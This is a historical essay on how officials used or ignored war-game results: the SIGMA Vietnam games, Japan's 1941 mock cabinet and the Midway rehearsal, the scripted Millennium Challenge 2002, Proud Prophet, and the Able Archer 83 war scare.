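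The game gave Ball a useful argument for doubts he was already forming on other grounds. He had worked on the American survey of the bombing of Germany, which found that its effects were limited. He also drew on Robert Johnson's report when he wrote a 67-page critique of Vietnam policy that autumn. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on this memorandum, he sent it to Rusk, McNamara and McGeorge Bundy on 5 October.

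McCone is a weaker example. Schneider and Ganz say the games reduced his confidence in bombing and escalation, as they did Ball's. But in early March, a month before the first 1964 game, he had already written that bombing would not win the war unless South Vietnam's government grew stronger. By 18 May he, McNamara and William Bundy were telling the president that the South might be lost without action against the North. His former assistant told Ford that McCone wanted any bombing to be sudden and large, for the shock effect. McCone attended only one session of the September game, and the same assistant said he hated war games. If the games did influence him, they turned him against graduated pressure, which put him closer to LeMay than to Ball.

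A few officials with less power also remembered the results. In April 1965 an officer in the CIA's estimates office cited the war games in a memo warning McCone that the enemy would persist under this kind of pressure. Ford knew of no reaction to the memo.

### Were the objections reasonable in 1964?

LeMay complained that the games did not give airpower enough weight. He had a point about that, though Ford offers no evidence for the charge of rigging. The Joint Chiefs wanted a heavy blow at the start. Mark Moyar, a military historian at Hillsdale College, said at the Hoover Institution panel that the SIGMA games mostly examined graduated pressure and would have been much more useful if they had explored intensified bombing and an invasion of the North. If he is right, the games are not grounds for rejecting LeMay's plan.

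Moyar thinks heavier bombing would have worked better, and cites 1972, when the United States bombed at full strength and Hanoi then agreed to a peace. That is a weak test of the 1964 idea, because by 1972 Washington was pulling out and wanted an agreement that would let it leave. The one it got allowed North Vietnamese troops to stay in the South, whereas the aim in 1964 was to make Hanoi give up the war. Intelligence officers also had reason to doubt heavy bombing. In November 1964 they told a White House working group that North Vietnam's economy was overwhelmingly agricultural and its villages largely self-sufficient, so wrecking its industry would hardly change most people's daily lives.

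According to Schneider and Ganz, McNamara objected that the games put human emotions above rational calculation of damage. He could have calculated how many power stations a given number of sorties would destroy, but not whether Ho would then give in, and Rostow's whole thesis depended on that. Blue believed Hanoi would yield and Red believed it would not, but both were relying equally on judgment.

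He was on firmer ground if he meant that a control team's ruling is not a measurement. Schneider, who admires these games, says much the same. In her view the staff "hunched in the correct direction", and if they had run the game a hundred or two hundred more times the outcomes might have been very different. (People would also have forgotten a SIGMA game that ended with Hanoi giving in.)

The complaint about sixty days is fair for bombing meant to wear down supplies. But graduated pressure was supposed to work by sending a message, and a message the other side understood should have some effect within two months. McGeorge Bundy reportedly called the conclusions "too harsh", which is not an argument about the game.

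So these officials had good reasons not to treat the games as forecasts, but much weaker reasons not to answer Ball's question. That only required explaining why the real Hanoi would behave differently from Red.

### Why the results changed nothing

Schneider and Ganz have found no evidence that the results got past McNamara to President Johnson. Kempster's article contains a competing claim, that the president "probably" read the findings of the State Department study and its war game. Robert Johnson based this on an assurance that people at the highest levels had read his report, which is thin evidence. The LBJ Presidential Library's 286-page folder *JCS -- SIGMA I-‘66, Game Documentation, 9/66* (1966) comes from the White House's national security files. The 1966 papers therefore did reach the president's staff, but this doesn't show that he read them.

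Officials also tended to leave out bad news when reporting to their superiors. In November 1964, the working group's intelligence officers judged that bombing would probably fail, but the final report to the president's senior advisers did not mention their dissent.

The 1965 game shows the problem of timing most clearly. The Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA II-65 Final Report* dates it to 26–30 July. Moyar puts the decisive White House meetings on 21 and 22 July, and Johnson announced the troop increase on 28 July, during the game. The staff had scheduled several hours to brief senior officials on the results but got thirty minutes, and the game's director complained about this for three paragraphs in his report.

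Historians disagree about what else went wrong. McMaster blames the president and the advisers who gave him what he wanted. Johnson needed to win the November 1964 election and then pass his domestic programme, and graduated pressure let him avoid choosing between a large war and withdrawal. A game that showed this middle course failing was unwelcome regardless of its quality.

Schneider goes further and suggests that the games may have served to delay a decision. William Bundy later described the planning of spring 1964 as an "emotional safety valve" for people who might otherwise have pushed the president to act, and she thinks the games helped keep the Joint Chiefs busy. This hypothesis would explain why very senior people kept playing games whose results nobody used, though Bundy was speaking of the planning in general.

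Moyar argues that Lyndon Johnson expected a long and bloody war and went ahead because he thought leaving would have worse consequences, an explanation that requires no trickery. According to the domino theory, which the administration had made official policy in March 1964, losing South Vietnam would bring most of Southeast Asia under communist rule or influence. Someone who believed this could accept every SIGMA finding about bombing and still bomb, because a plan that would probably fail looked better than certain disaster. Robert Johnson admitted that his own study offered no alternative strategy.

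The best explanation for the games' lack of influence seems to be that they tested whether the plan would work, while the decision depended at least as much on what would happen without it. According to Schneider, the 1962 game looked a little at how losing Laos would affect its neighbours, but the later games assumed the domino theory. The CIA's estimators examined the theory in June 1964 at the president's request, about ten weeks after it became official policy. They concluded that no country in the region was likely to fall quickly, with the possible exception of Cambodia.

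## Results set aside or rewritten: Japan in 1941 and 1942, and Millennium Challenge 2002

Officials mostly ignored the SIGMA results but did not change them. In August 1941 a Japanese minister reportedly disputed a game's forecast of defeat and told the players to keep quiet. The following spring a Japanese admiral overruled dice results while rehearsing the attack on Midway. In 2002 American commanders restored a simulated fleet that their own Red team had sunk and restricted Red until it lost. They then had to explain what their victory showed.

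### A mock cabinet foresees defeat

The Japanese government opened the Total War Research Institute in October 1940. According to *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy*, a post-war history, the institute produced studies and had no role in advising the government. The best-known account of its game comes from a 1983 book by the writer Naoki Inose, who interviewed former players. He describes about thirty-five men, mostly in their thirties, on loan from ministries, the armed forces and companies. In the summer of 1941 they formed a mock cabinet, and the institute's staff gave them events to respond to.

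*Records of the Progress of Theoretical Manoeuvers for Total War* (1941), which exists in English, seems to be part of the institute's own record. In the turn for August 1941, the cabinet of "Blue Country" decided to delay "A's conciliatory proposal to N" and to assure D that N would not attack as long as D kept to its treaty with N. N is evidently Japan and A the United States. D is probably the Soviet Union, which had signed a neutrality pact with Japan that April. The players were therefore working on much the same questions as the real cabinet, at about the same time.

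Friar Musings' *Momentum to War* (2026), a blog post on the months before Pearl Harbor, reports that by late August the institute had concluded that Japan would lose any war with the United States. Inose's players expected early victories, then a long war that Japan could not sustain once it lost the ships carrying its oil, and finally a Soviet attack. The war went roughly that way, apart from the atomic bomb.

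The players presented their findings at the prime minister's residence on 27 and 28 August, with Hideki Tojo, then the army minister, present. As Inose tells it, Tojo thanked them and said that this was only a desk exercise and that real war was different. Japan had not expected to beat Russia in 1904, he said, yet it had won, and the players had left out the unexpected events that decide wars. He then told them not to talk about the exercise. This account relies on what people remembered some forty years later, so the gist is more reliable than the exact wording.

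Tojo had a point about surprise, but the players' conclusion rested on ships, oil and industrial output, which a lucky battle would not have changed much. The Russo-Japanese War was also a poor precedent, because it was limited and ended in a negotiated peace. In late October 1941 Japanese leaders predicted success in the opening operations, and the mock cabinet would have agreed, but the leaders had no comparable answer about the years after that.

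The game probably didn't tell Tojo anything new. Friar Musings notes that the War Ministry, which he headed, and the army's intelligence staff had made similar estimates, so, as with SIGMA, it is hard to say what the game added. Nobody rewrote the result, and a minister may reasonably disagree with a game. The order to keep quiet did more harm than Tojo's disagreement, because it stopped anyone else from checking whether his objection was sound. Tojo became prime minister in October, and Japan attacked in December.

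### The dice at Midway

In early May 1942 the Combined Fleet, Japan's main naval command, rehearsed its next operations aboard the battleship *Yamato*. The plan was to seize Midway, an American-held atoll in the central Pacific, and destroy the American carriers when they came to defend it. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, the fleet's chief of staff, was the chief umpire, so he was judging a plan his own staff had written.

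The Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021) describes the best-known incident. The officer playing the Americans sent Midway-based bombers against the Japanese carriers, and an umpire's dice roll gave nine hits, enough to sink *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Ugaki thought this was ludicrous. In the usual version, he cut the hits to three, which sank *Kaga* and lightly damaged *Akagi*, and *Kaga* then reappeared for the game's next stage, an attack on Fiji and New Caledonia.

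Writers often use the story as a parable. According to U.S. Naval Institute's *War Game Raises Questions* (2002), umpires cancelled the loss of several carriers because they did not want to offend their superiors. That can't be quite right if the man who overruled the dice was the senior officer. The details about *Kaga* come from a 1955 book by two Japanese officers, Mitsuo Fuchida and Masatake Okumiya. According to StrategyPage's *Book Review*, Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully showed in *Shattered Sword*, their re-examination of the battle, that Fuchida had made up much of his account. They also dismiss the game as "four days of scripted silliness".

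Ugaki's ruling looks more reasonable than its reputation suggests. In the real battle on 4 June, aircraft based on Midway attacked the Japanese carriers repeatedly and hit none of them. Dive bombers from American carriers did the damage. The losses rolled in the game were therefore right, but they were attributed to land-based bombers, and an umpire was right to doubt that those bombers would score nine hits. Putting *Kaga* back for a later operation was also ordinary practice, since the staff wanted to rehearse that operation with a full fleet.

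*Battle of Midway*, from the US Navy's Naval History and Heritage Command, gives a more damaging account, in which the officer playing the Americans did what Admiral Nimitz later did and the umpire ruled his actions "impossible". If that happened, it was much worse than changing a dice roll. The staff could argue about whether a number produced by dice was reasonable, but here the umpire would have thrown out an opponent's unexpected move, which is the main thing a game has to offer.

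Still, a better game probably would not have saved the carriers. The Americans had broken enough of the Japanese codes to know where to wait. Admiral Yamamoto, who commanded the Combined Fleet, had poor reconnaissance and refused to consider that the enemy might know his plan. A fair ruling would have helped only if it had persuaded him to consider that possibility, and the Naval War College Museum judges that the Japanese navy treated the game as a formality.

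### A $250 million test

Millennium Challenge 2002 ran from 24 July to 15 August. Its sponsor was Joint Forces Command, the American headquarters that worked on getting the separate armed services to fight together. Congress had ordered the event, which had to include both live troops and computer simulation. *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015), which draws on interviews with most of the senior officials, puts the cost at $250 million over two years. About 13,500 people took part, at seventeen simulation sites and nine live training sites.

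Millennium Challenge 2002 was meant to assess "rapid decisive operations", the idea that American forces with better information could defeat a regional power quickly by striking what it most depended on. Two other concepts supported this idea. Effects-based operations meant choosing military, diplomatic and economic actions for their combined effect on the enemy. Operational net assessment meant pooling intelligence to model the enemy as a system and predict its reactions.

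The scenario was set in the Persian Gulf in 2007. Army Lieutenant General B. B. Bell led a Blue team of 350, and Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, led a Red team of 90 that most people took to be Iraq or Iran. General William Kernan, who headed Joint Forces Command, personally chose Van Riper. Kernan told reporters on 18 July, "This is free play," and said Red could win, according to the *Army Times* story reproduced in Fabius Maximus' *Recommended reading* (2008).

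Van Riper had reason to be wary. In a smaller game the year before, Zenko writes, the control team told him that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, although Blue had never found them. Joint Forces Command then reported to Congress that the game had supported its concepts. When he complained, officials promised him an honest, free-play exercise next time.

The written plans were less open than the promise. Van Riper's secret report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (Van Riper, 2002), quotes the command's definition of a successful experiment as "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of the concept, which did not include rejecting it. Blue also had weapons that would not exist in 2007. By his count, it fired 117 interceptors of a type whose first fifty were due in 2008.

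### Ten minutes in the Gulf

Van Riper expected Blue to intercept his communications, so he sent sensitive orders by courier and had control towers signal aircraft with lights. According to Julian Borger's *When 'Saddam' won the war*, a newspaper interview with Van Riper, the order to attack went out as a coded message from minarets at the call to prayer.

Blue opened with an ultimatum that amounted to a demand for surrender. The Bush administration had recently announced a doctrine of pre-emptive attack, and Blue's ships were already in the Gulf. Van Riper tried twice to start talks, without success. On 26 July he flew about two-thirds of his strike aircraft over land as a rehearsal, and Blue did not react. When a second amphibious group came through the straits early the next morning, he "saw no option except to strike Blue first".

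Red fired missiles from the shore, from commercial ships and from low-flying aircraft that kept radio silence, while speedboats full of explosives attacked the fleet. The attack overwhelmed Aegis, the radar system that tracks incoming missiles so the fleet can shoot them down. Zenko counts nineteen ships sunk, including the carrier and five amphibious ships, while Borger counts sixteen. Van Riper said the attack was over in five minutes, maybe ten.

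The control team then ruled that Blue had lost four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper wrote that the staff had worked backwards from the ships Blue needed to continue. Kernan more or less agreed, telling Zenko that he had little choice because real paratroopers and marines were waiting to carry out a landing.

### What Red could no longer do

Some restrictions on Red predated the attack, and many more followed it. Van Riper listed them with the reasons he heard.

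| When | Restriction | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Before play | No attacks on Blue's forces as they moved into the Gulf | Blue could not revise its orders in that interval |
| Every night, 9 p.m. to 9 a.m. | No major Red attacks unless Blue acted first | Too few staff to run play around the clock |
| 27 July | No shooting down of a chartered airliner | The computer handling Blue's deployment could not stop or change its run |
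| 29 July | Switch on air-defence radars so that Blue could hit them, then turn off any that survived | The simulation had to match the live landings |
| 29 July and 1 August | No chemical weapons | Out of character for Red's commander; later, Blue's response would be too highly classified |
| 5 August | Surrender two of four disputed islands | Blue did not have enough force to take all four |

Most of these reasons are practical, and some are convincing because they are so mundane. The explanation for the ban on chemical weapons, however, kept changing. In September Kernan gave a third explanation, that contamination would have delayed the landing and he had the transport aircraft for only 36 hours. That is probably the real reason, and it is a reasonable one. Telling Van Riper that he was playing out of character turned a scheduling problem into a question of whether he was playing his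 role faithfully, and he disputed it with some force. According to the written profile of the general he was playing, the general would use chemical weapons if Blue invaded.

The control team also had trouble representing Red accurately. After Blue bombed Red's communications, the staff assumed that Red would switch to mobile and satellite phones, which Blue could intercept. They dropped the assumption only after detailed briefings on how Red's commander ran his forces.

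On 29 July Van Riper discovered that Red's chief of staff, George Utter, was giving the team different orders from his own. Utter was a full-time employee of Joint Forces Command, and the orders came from the exercise director, his real-life boss. To spare Utter from choosing between them, Van Riper stepped down as commander and stayed on as an adviser. From then on, he wrote, Blue was not fighting a thinking enemy, and from at least 31 July the result was "preordained". The staff scripted the location of Red's commander each day from 5 August until 9 August, when Blue killed him in the exercise as scheduled.

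He finished his report on 12 August and gave six copies to senior officers, who never replied. He had also emailed colleagues about his concerns, and someone passed the email to the *Army Times*, which ran the story on 16 August. The Pentagon did not release the report until 2024, and then only with deletions.

### The commanders' defence

Kernan answered his critics at a Pentagon briefing on 17 September, recorded in *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), and gave a good explanation of the sinking. Commercial shipping confined the real amphibious ships to fixed lanes off the American coast. The simulation copied their positions, which put the virtual fleet within sight of Red's shore, although the navy would normally have stayed over the horizon. The staff had also switched off the ships' simulated self-defence systems because these kept firing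 at civilian traffic.

That makes the sinking partly an artefact of the game, though it is hard to say how large a part. Van Riper reports that a retired naval officer with thirty years' experience in surface ships assessed the damage. When the staff found that the software prevented Blue from shooting down air-launched missiles, the officer recounted without any hits from those missiles, and Blue lost one ship fewer. This check does not cover the effect of the fleet's position close to the shore.

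General Peter Pace, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, defended the restart itself. If Red killed him on the first day, he said, he could sit idle for thirteen days or come back to life and provide thirteen more days of experiment. Van Riper told Borger that he agreed in principle, but he objected that the command had advertised free play as a way to validate its concepts.

Kernan replied that Van Riper had judged an experiment as if it were an exercise. He said an exercise assesses how well troops carry out existing doctrine, while an experiment tests new ideas and needs particular conditions. He regretted using the phrase "free play" but denied that anyone had fixed the outcome in advance.

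The distinction doesn't help him much, because an experiment needs more protection from a fixed result than a training exercise does. If the landing has to happen so that a commander can practise planning one, scripting the enemy is sensible, and the staff learn something about planning. But they learn very little about whether rapid decisive operations would defeat an enemy, which was the question they had set out to study.

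Joint Forces Command eventually conceded in its 752-page final report, which the public could not read for about a decade, that the staff had constrained Red's free play "to the point where the end state was scripted", and that this ensured a Blue victory. Zenko, who quotes the passage, also criticizes Red's commander, Van Riper. He thinks Van Riper had made up his mind about the concepts beforehand and set out to discredit them. He also thinks Congress's demand for live forces made trouble inevitable.

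### Restarting, constraining and validating

Popular accounts tend to use "rigged" for three different acts that followed the sinking, only some of which were wrong.

Restarting play was legitimate as long as the first run and its causes stayed in the record. Thousands of troops had only a short time to train, and they would have learned nothing more from a game that stopped on its fourth day. The evidence conflicts on whether this condition was met. Gary Anderson, who played on Red, and Dave Dilegge, a contractor on a separate team that challenged the plans, write in *Six Rules for Wargaming* (2015) that the fleet was restored several times and that Red lost capabilities each time. They add that the control team broke a promise to count the earlier runs in the analysis. Zenko and Van Riper describe only one restoration. The final report did cover Red's surprise attack, though according to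 Nate Jones, in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, it described the loss of the carrier group as "moderately unsuccessful".

The first run was also instructive, even though the ships were in the wrong place. Major General Dean Cash, who ran the experiments, admitted in September that operational net assessment had "obviously" failed, because Blue's staff had no idea that Red was about to strike. Blue's intelligence summary of 15 July had noted that Red seemed to be training for simultaneous air and surface attacks on a valuable ship. The fleet's position doesn't explain why nobody acted on the summary.

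Constraining Red can be legitimate too. Almost every game limits what the adversary may do, and a control team that needs a landing to go ahead can say so. The fault is hiding the constraints from the people who will rely on the result. Kernan had told the public that Red was free to win. In August, according to a *New York Times* report summarised in Dawn, officers would not say whether they had restarted the exercise. Van Riper didn't know whether even Bell, Blue's commander, had heard that Red could not use its chemical weapons. Sending orders to Red through its chief of staff made the concealment worse, because the team looked independent to anyone who didn't know about the orders.

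The serious offence was reporting the constrained result as validation, and the evidence is strongest on this point. On 1 August, Blue's commander cited a special-forces raid as a sign that operational net assessment worked. Van Riper writes that the target information had come straight from the control team, and that the staff later worked backwards to connect the raid to the assessment's database. An Air Force general told Air & Space Forces Magazine that stealth aircraft had managed to "kick down the door" of the enemy's air defences. At least some of those defences had been ordered to switch on their radars and absorb the strikes.

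The commanders attributed the sinking to unrealistic conditions. If such conditions disqualify Red's success as evidence about a real war, they also disqualify Blue's victory, which involved exposed radars and scripted surrenders.

How far the command went in claiming validation is less clear than the popular account suggests. Zenko says officials told the press that every major concept had been validated, and the trade magazine SIGNAL reported that the event had "tested and validated" concepts. By mid-September Kernan was more careful, saying that only two of the four main concepts were ready to go forward: a standing headquarters staff and a group linking commanders to civilian agencies. He was holding back effects-based operations and operational net assessment. The protest may have influenced him, but nothing in the record shows that it did.

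An outside panel reached similar conclusions the following year. In the Defense Science Board's *Phase I Report of the DSB Task Force on Joint Experimentation* (2003), the panel accepted the standing headquarters and the shared information network as real results. It was not convinced that the event had revealed much about effects-based operations, and it could not tell how far Red had been able to contest Blue's entry into the region. It also complained that the command had not separated what happened in the experiment from its own interpretations and opinions. The panel heard only short presentations and did not examine the design, so its agreement with Van Riper is partial, but it had no stake in the dispute.

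Red's attack is better evidence of a possibility that Blue had not planned for than of the foresight about the Iraq war that later writers credit to the game. Nate Jones says Red's victory foreshadowed the challenges of the 2003 invasion. The enemy in Iraq did avoid American strengths, as Red had, but Iraq did not sink a fleet, and American forces took Baghdad in about three weeks. Bell, who lost the ships, also saw the attack as something Blue had not planned for. He told Zenko that everyone had learned from the disaster, and he estimated that he set up at least twenty red teams in his later commands.

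## Proud Prophet and Able Archer, 1983: a game credited with changing strategy and an exercise an adversary may have misread

General Bell learned from his sunken fleet partly because he had commanded it. Two even more senior officials took a similar role in the summer of 1983, when Caspar Weinberger, President Reagan's defense secretary, and General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, secretly made the American decisions in Proud Prophet, a game about war with the Soviet Union. They used actual war plans, and the game ended with half a billion dead. That November, NATO rehearsed its procedures for using nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Soviet forces monitored it closely, and some of them went on alert.

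### The secretary plays through a stand-in

Most of what the public knows about Proud Prophet comes from people who were there. The Defense Department has released the after-action report, but with heavy deletions. The best open account, War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, relies mainly on a *New York Times* article, a book by Paul Bracken, who chronicled the game, and an interview with Phillip Karber, who helped create it.

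The idea for Proud Prophet came from Schelling. He had wanted to run a superpower crisis game in the Kennedy years, but McNamara opposed it. In November 1981 Schelling discussed one with Weinberger and Vessey's predecessor. The game was meant to test existing war plans, especially for the defence of Western Europe, under the stress of a crisis. Karber ran a small strategy centre that reported directly to the secretary and the chairman. Preparations took a year and a half and included a trial run and a separate game about mobilizing industry.

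Weinberger agreed to take part, but he thought that the other players would behave differently if they knew he was playing and that a press leak would alert Moscow at a tense time. Karber therefore stood in for him, and Ray Sitton, a retired Air Force general, stood in for Vessey.

Several hundred people from the armed services, the CIA, the State Department and other agencies played Proud Prophet. The fighting phase began on 13 June 1983 and took twelve days of round-the-clock play, spread over seven weeks. The Red team, made up of Defense Department staff, intelligence analysts and others, followed Soviet war plans as American experts understood them. Blue used a modified version of the American nuclear war plan and NATO's official doctrine, MC 14/3, which had three stages: direct defence, deliberate escalation and general nuclear response. Schelling directed the control team.

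### From artillery shells to general war

The game opened with a Soviet biological attack on Bonn, the West German capital. NATO needed four days to work out who was responsible, then took up defensive positions along the whole West German border. The Soviet bloc invaded. NATO held, though only just in the north, and the Soviet side hit NATO air bases with chemical weapons to reduce sorties against its tanks.

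When Red began to break through, Weinberger ordered limited use of low-yield nuclear artillery shells. Red replied in kind to stop reinforcements from reaching the front. The front stabilized, but both sides moved on to more powerful weapons, which wrecked ports and bridges in Western Europe and Poland. They explained their actions over a hotline, but neither trusted the other. They then fired strategic weapons at military targets, including a Soviet naval base on the Baltic, and also damaged cities. The war spread to Hawaii, Alaska and America's allies in Asia. The continental United States and nearly all of the European Soviet Union had not been attacked when Weinberger ordered the last stage, massive strikes on Soviet nuclear forces, other military targets and cities.

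In this sequence Red mostly matched what Blue had done, and Weinberger ordered the general strike, although Karber says that Red answered limited strikes with massive retaliation. The game is therefore better evidence about American doctrine than about Soviet behaviour. Blue was played about as realistically as a game allows, because the actual secretary of defense and chairman of the Joint Chiefs were following real plans, although in a war the president would have made these decisions.

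Red's players were Americans guessing at Soviet choices. A CIA report published by the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that collects declassified documents, gives their guesses some support. But the CIA analysts, writing no earlier than 1985, judged that Soviet doctrine had "a strong bias for preemption on a massive scale", which would mean Red was too patient.

The outcome is weaker evidence of how likely such a war was, because the scenario began with an attack on a capital and an invasion so that staff could test war plans. Players in MIT's games, which could start from a smaller crisis, had mostly avoided nuclear weapons. The finding about signals is more general. The after-action report concluded that what one side thinks are "simple and clear signals are hard for the other side to understand". Averch and Lavin had seen the same problem in 1964, also between teams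 that had a hotline.

### Did the game change American strategy?

Bracken claims that Proud Prophet changed American strategy. He writes that Weinberger and Vessey found many strategic concepts irresponsible or beyond American capabilities, and that these were "immediately thrown out". The discarded ideas included early use of nuclear weapons and launch on warning, which means firing missiles as soon as sensors report an incoming attack. The two men also stopped assuming that the Soviets would accept a ceasefire after a limited nuclear strike.

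Official policy before the game was different. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Protracted Nuclear War*, the defence guidance Weinberger signed in March 1982 embraced the idea of a protracted nuclear war. In May Reagan ordered "a capability to sustain protracted nuclear conflict". If Weinberger gave up these ideas a year later, his position changed substantially.

The change is hard to find in the written record. MC 14/3 remained NATO's strategy until 1991 and still included deliberate escalation. The United States also kept the option of launching on warning long after 1983. The released version of the after-action report omits the findings and their "real world implications," so the best evidence for or against Bracken's claim may still be secret.

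If the administration also began to talk more carefully about nuclear war, the game isn't the only possible reason. Reagan said in a radio address in April 1982, fourteen months before play began, that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". He announced his missile-defence programme in March 1983. Large protest movements in America and Europe were also pressing for restraint.

Bracken may still be right about the two men. Many of the concepts they rejected may have been competing proposals from the Pentagon and outside experts, and rejecting a proposal leaves no trace in official doctrine. Bracken has also described the main lesson more modestly, as Weinberger's discovery that "we were woefully unprepared to deal with a crisis". That is easy to believe, but discovering a lack of preparation is far from adopting a new strategy.

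### Learning by deciding

Proud Prophet had a clear advantage over most games because its sponsor, Weinberger, chose each step himself and had the authority to act on what he learned. Nobody had to brief him on the results, whereas the SIGMA staff of 1965 had barely got a hearing. Several analysts had surely told him that limited strikes might not stay limited. Ordering the artillery shells and then having to respond to Red's reply gave him a different kind of evidence, which was probably harder to dismiss as someone else's opinion.

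However, SIGMA's senior players did not make it influential. In a Hoover Institution podcast (2024), Schneider attributes this to timing. She finds that games matter when people play them before forming an opinion, including early in their careers, and that by 1964 McNamara already knew roughly what he wanted to do in Vietnam. Her main example of games that did matter is a set on Berlin that Schelling ran at Camp David. Schelling recalled that the players became so absorbed that they needed time to re-enter society, and Kennedy administration officials later referred back to events in the games.

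Schneider's Berlin example is weaker than it sounds. Schneider puts the games in the 1950s, before the Berlin crisis, but Schelling ran the Camp David games in September 1961, a few weeks after the Berlin Wall went up, when officials had already been arguing about Berlin for months. Weinberger doesn't fit the timing explanation neatly either, since he had already signed the 1982 guidance. But he had asked for a test of the plans, while some of the SIGMA players were busy defending one. Officials' willingness to hear that a plan is flawed may matter as much as timing.

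Learning this way can also mislead. Weinberger came away with a vivid memory of how the Soviets respond to a limited strike, but the "Soviets" were his own department's staff and American intelligence analysts. Levine worried that a story seems more probable once people have played it through. That risk is greater for a defense secretary, because fewer people will correct him.

### An exercise with new details

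Able Archer was an annual command post exercise, in which headquarters staff send each other the messages they would send in a war while few forces move. NATO used it to practise approving and ordering nuclear strikes. NATO's supreme commander decided before the start to reduce the level of nuclear exchange, which suggests that the enemy, Orange, followed a script. This comes from the US Strategic Air Command's after-action report, posted by the National Security Archive. That report dates the exercise to 7–11 November 1983, while a British report gives 2–11 November, probably because it counts the preliminary messages. Play ended after simulated nuclear strikes on the last morning.

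Several details were new that year. NATO had substantially changed its procedures and message formats for moving from conventional to nuclear war. In earlier years the exercise began with forces already at General Alert, the highest level, but in 1983 the staff first sent messages that moved imaginary forces up through each stage of alert. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Nate Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) adds others. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. Earlier that autumn, as part of the same series of exercises, 170 flights had carried 19,000 American soldiers to Europe under radio silence. Staff sometimes mistakenly called bomber sorties "strikes" on the air.

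The Soviet leadership was already nervous. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner in September, and NATO was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which could reach Soviet targets very quickly. Since 1981 the KGB had been running Operation RYaN, an effort to detect preparations for a surprise nuclear attack. Its officers abroad reported warning signs, and a computer model weighed some 40,000 military, political and economic factors. The model calculated that Soviet power would fall to 45 per cent of American power by 1984. (The head of East Germany's foreign intelligence service doubted that Soviet computing was up to much.)

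During Able Archer the Soviets flew more than 36 intelligence missions, significantly more than in previous exercises. They suspended all other flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep aircraft available for combat, and moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage sites to the units that would deliver them. They also put air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert.

Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the head of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe, saw signs of this and decided not to raise the alert level of Western forces. In 1989, shortly before he retired, he wrote that one Soviet air army's alert had "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". He asked what might have happened if his side had responded with its own alert.

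### How frightened was Moscow?

American intelligence agencies first concluded that Moscow was not frightened. Their formal estimates in May and August 1984 stated that Soviet leaders did not see "a genuine danger of imminent conflict" and treated Soviet statements as propaganda. British officials had raised their concerns in Washington, but some Americans suspected them of trying to get Reagan to tone down his language.

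Perroots's memo led to a new investigation by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers. For its report, *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), the board read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. It concluded that the Soviet fear was genuine and that American actions might have unintentionally put relations with Moscow on "a hair trigger".

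The Board mainly criticized the analysts' method. Soviet behaviour had at least three possible explanations: propaganda to slow the American build-up, a power struggle in the Kremlin, or real fear of a first strike. The Board wanted analysts to weigh each explanation by its probability and by the harm that would follow if the United States wrongly rejected it. An analyst in 1984 could reasonably have thought propaganda or a power struggle more likely than fear. But wrongly rejecting fear would have been much more dangerous than wrongly rejecting either of the others, so the estimates should have presented it as a serious possibility, whether or not Moscow was actually afraid.

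The historian Simon Miles thinks the scare is largely a myth. In War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2021), he argues that American intelligence conclusions cannot settle the question because it concerns what the Warsaw Pact perceived. He says that intelligence documents from the former Warsaw Pact states and interviews with senior Soviet officials do not support the story that the exercise nearly got out of control. His objection is fair in the Board's case, since the Board recommended interviewing Soviet officials because Americans had not yet done so.

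The archives of Moscow's allies also show what Moscow told them better than they show what Soviet leaders feared, and the relevant Russian archives have since closed, according to the National Security Archive. One Soviet source does support the idea of confusion. Colonel Levadov wrote in a confidential General Staff journal in February 1984 that NATO's 1983 exercises had come so close to real combat conditions that "it was difficult to catch the difference" between training and preparing an attack. He did not write that anyone had mistaken one for the other, and officers have reasons to exaggerate an enemy's readiness.

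Miles and the Board disagree more about what the alert meant than about the alert itself. Even CIA staff replying to Perroots accepted that Soviet air forces in Central Europe had taken up "an abnormally high alert posture". A cautious military might do that while thinking an attack very unlikely. The Board wrote only that "at least some Soviet forces" were preparing to pre-empt or counterattack, and preparing to counterattack does not require a plan to strike first. It seems that Soviet commanders took real precautions, but that nobody has shown that the leadership came close to ordering a strike.

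The risk then depended mostly on how each side responded to the other's precautions. The CIA staff warned that a different officer in Perroots's position might have recommended an American alert with "serious escalatory consequences". The Board thought his decision not to recommend one was correct but credited it to instinct, because nobody had given him guidance on what such Soviet moves might mean.

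Able Archer's effect on Reagan is also uncertain. On 18 November he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that somebody ought to reassure them. But his daily intelligence briefings during the exercise had not mentioned Able Archer or the Soviet response, so he was probably reacting to broader reports of Soviet anxiety. In June 1984, after reading a CIA memo on the signs of Soviet alarm, he called the events "really scary". His former national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, remembered him as much more dismissive.

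### What an exercise looks like from outside

Soviet eavesdroppers may have been more alarmed because they were skilled enough to notice the new message formats. Western planners had tended to assume that Moscow's spies were too good to misunderstand a defensive exercise, as if more information were always reassuring.

Appleget, Kline and Wirtz (2018), in *Do Wargames Impact Deterrence?*, explain why an adversary would take notice of a game or exercise. It uses money and scarce staff time, so it looks more sincere than a speech. It can reveal weapons and methods that a government is only considering. It is also vivid, especially if it touches on something the observer already fears.

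An exercise can also teach an adversary something useful. In a 1932 American exercise, carrier aircraft approached from the north and surprised the defenders of Pearl Harbor on a Sunday. Japanese observers were present, and historians credit their reports with influencing a 1936 Japanese study that proposed opening a war with such an attack, while the American defenders made less use of the lesson. Appleget and colleagues found no clear case of a game deterring anyone, and the signals from games are probably weaker than those from moving troops.

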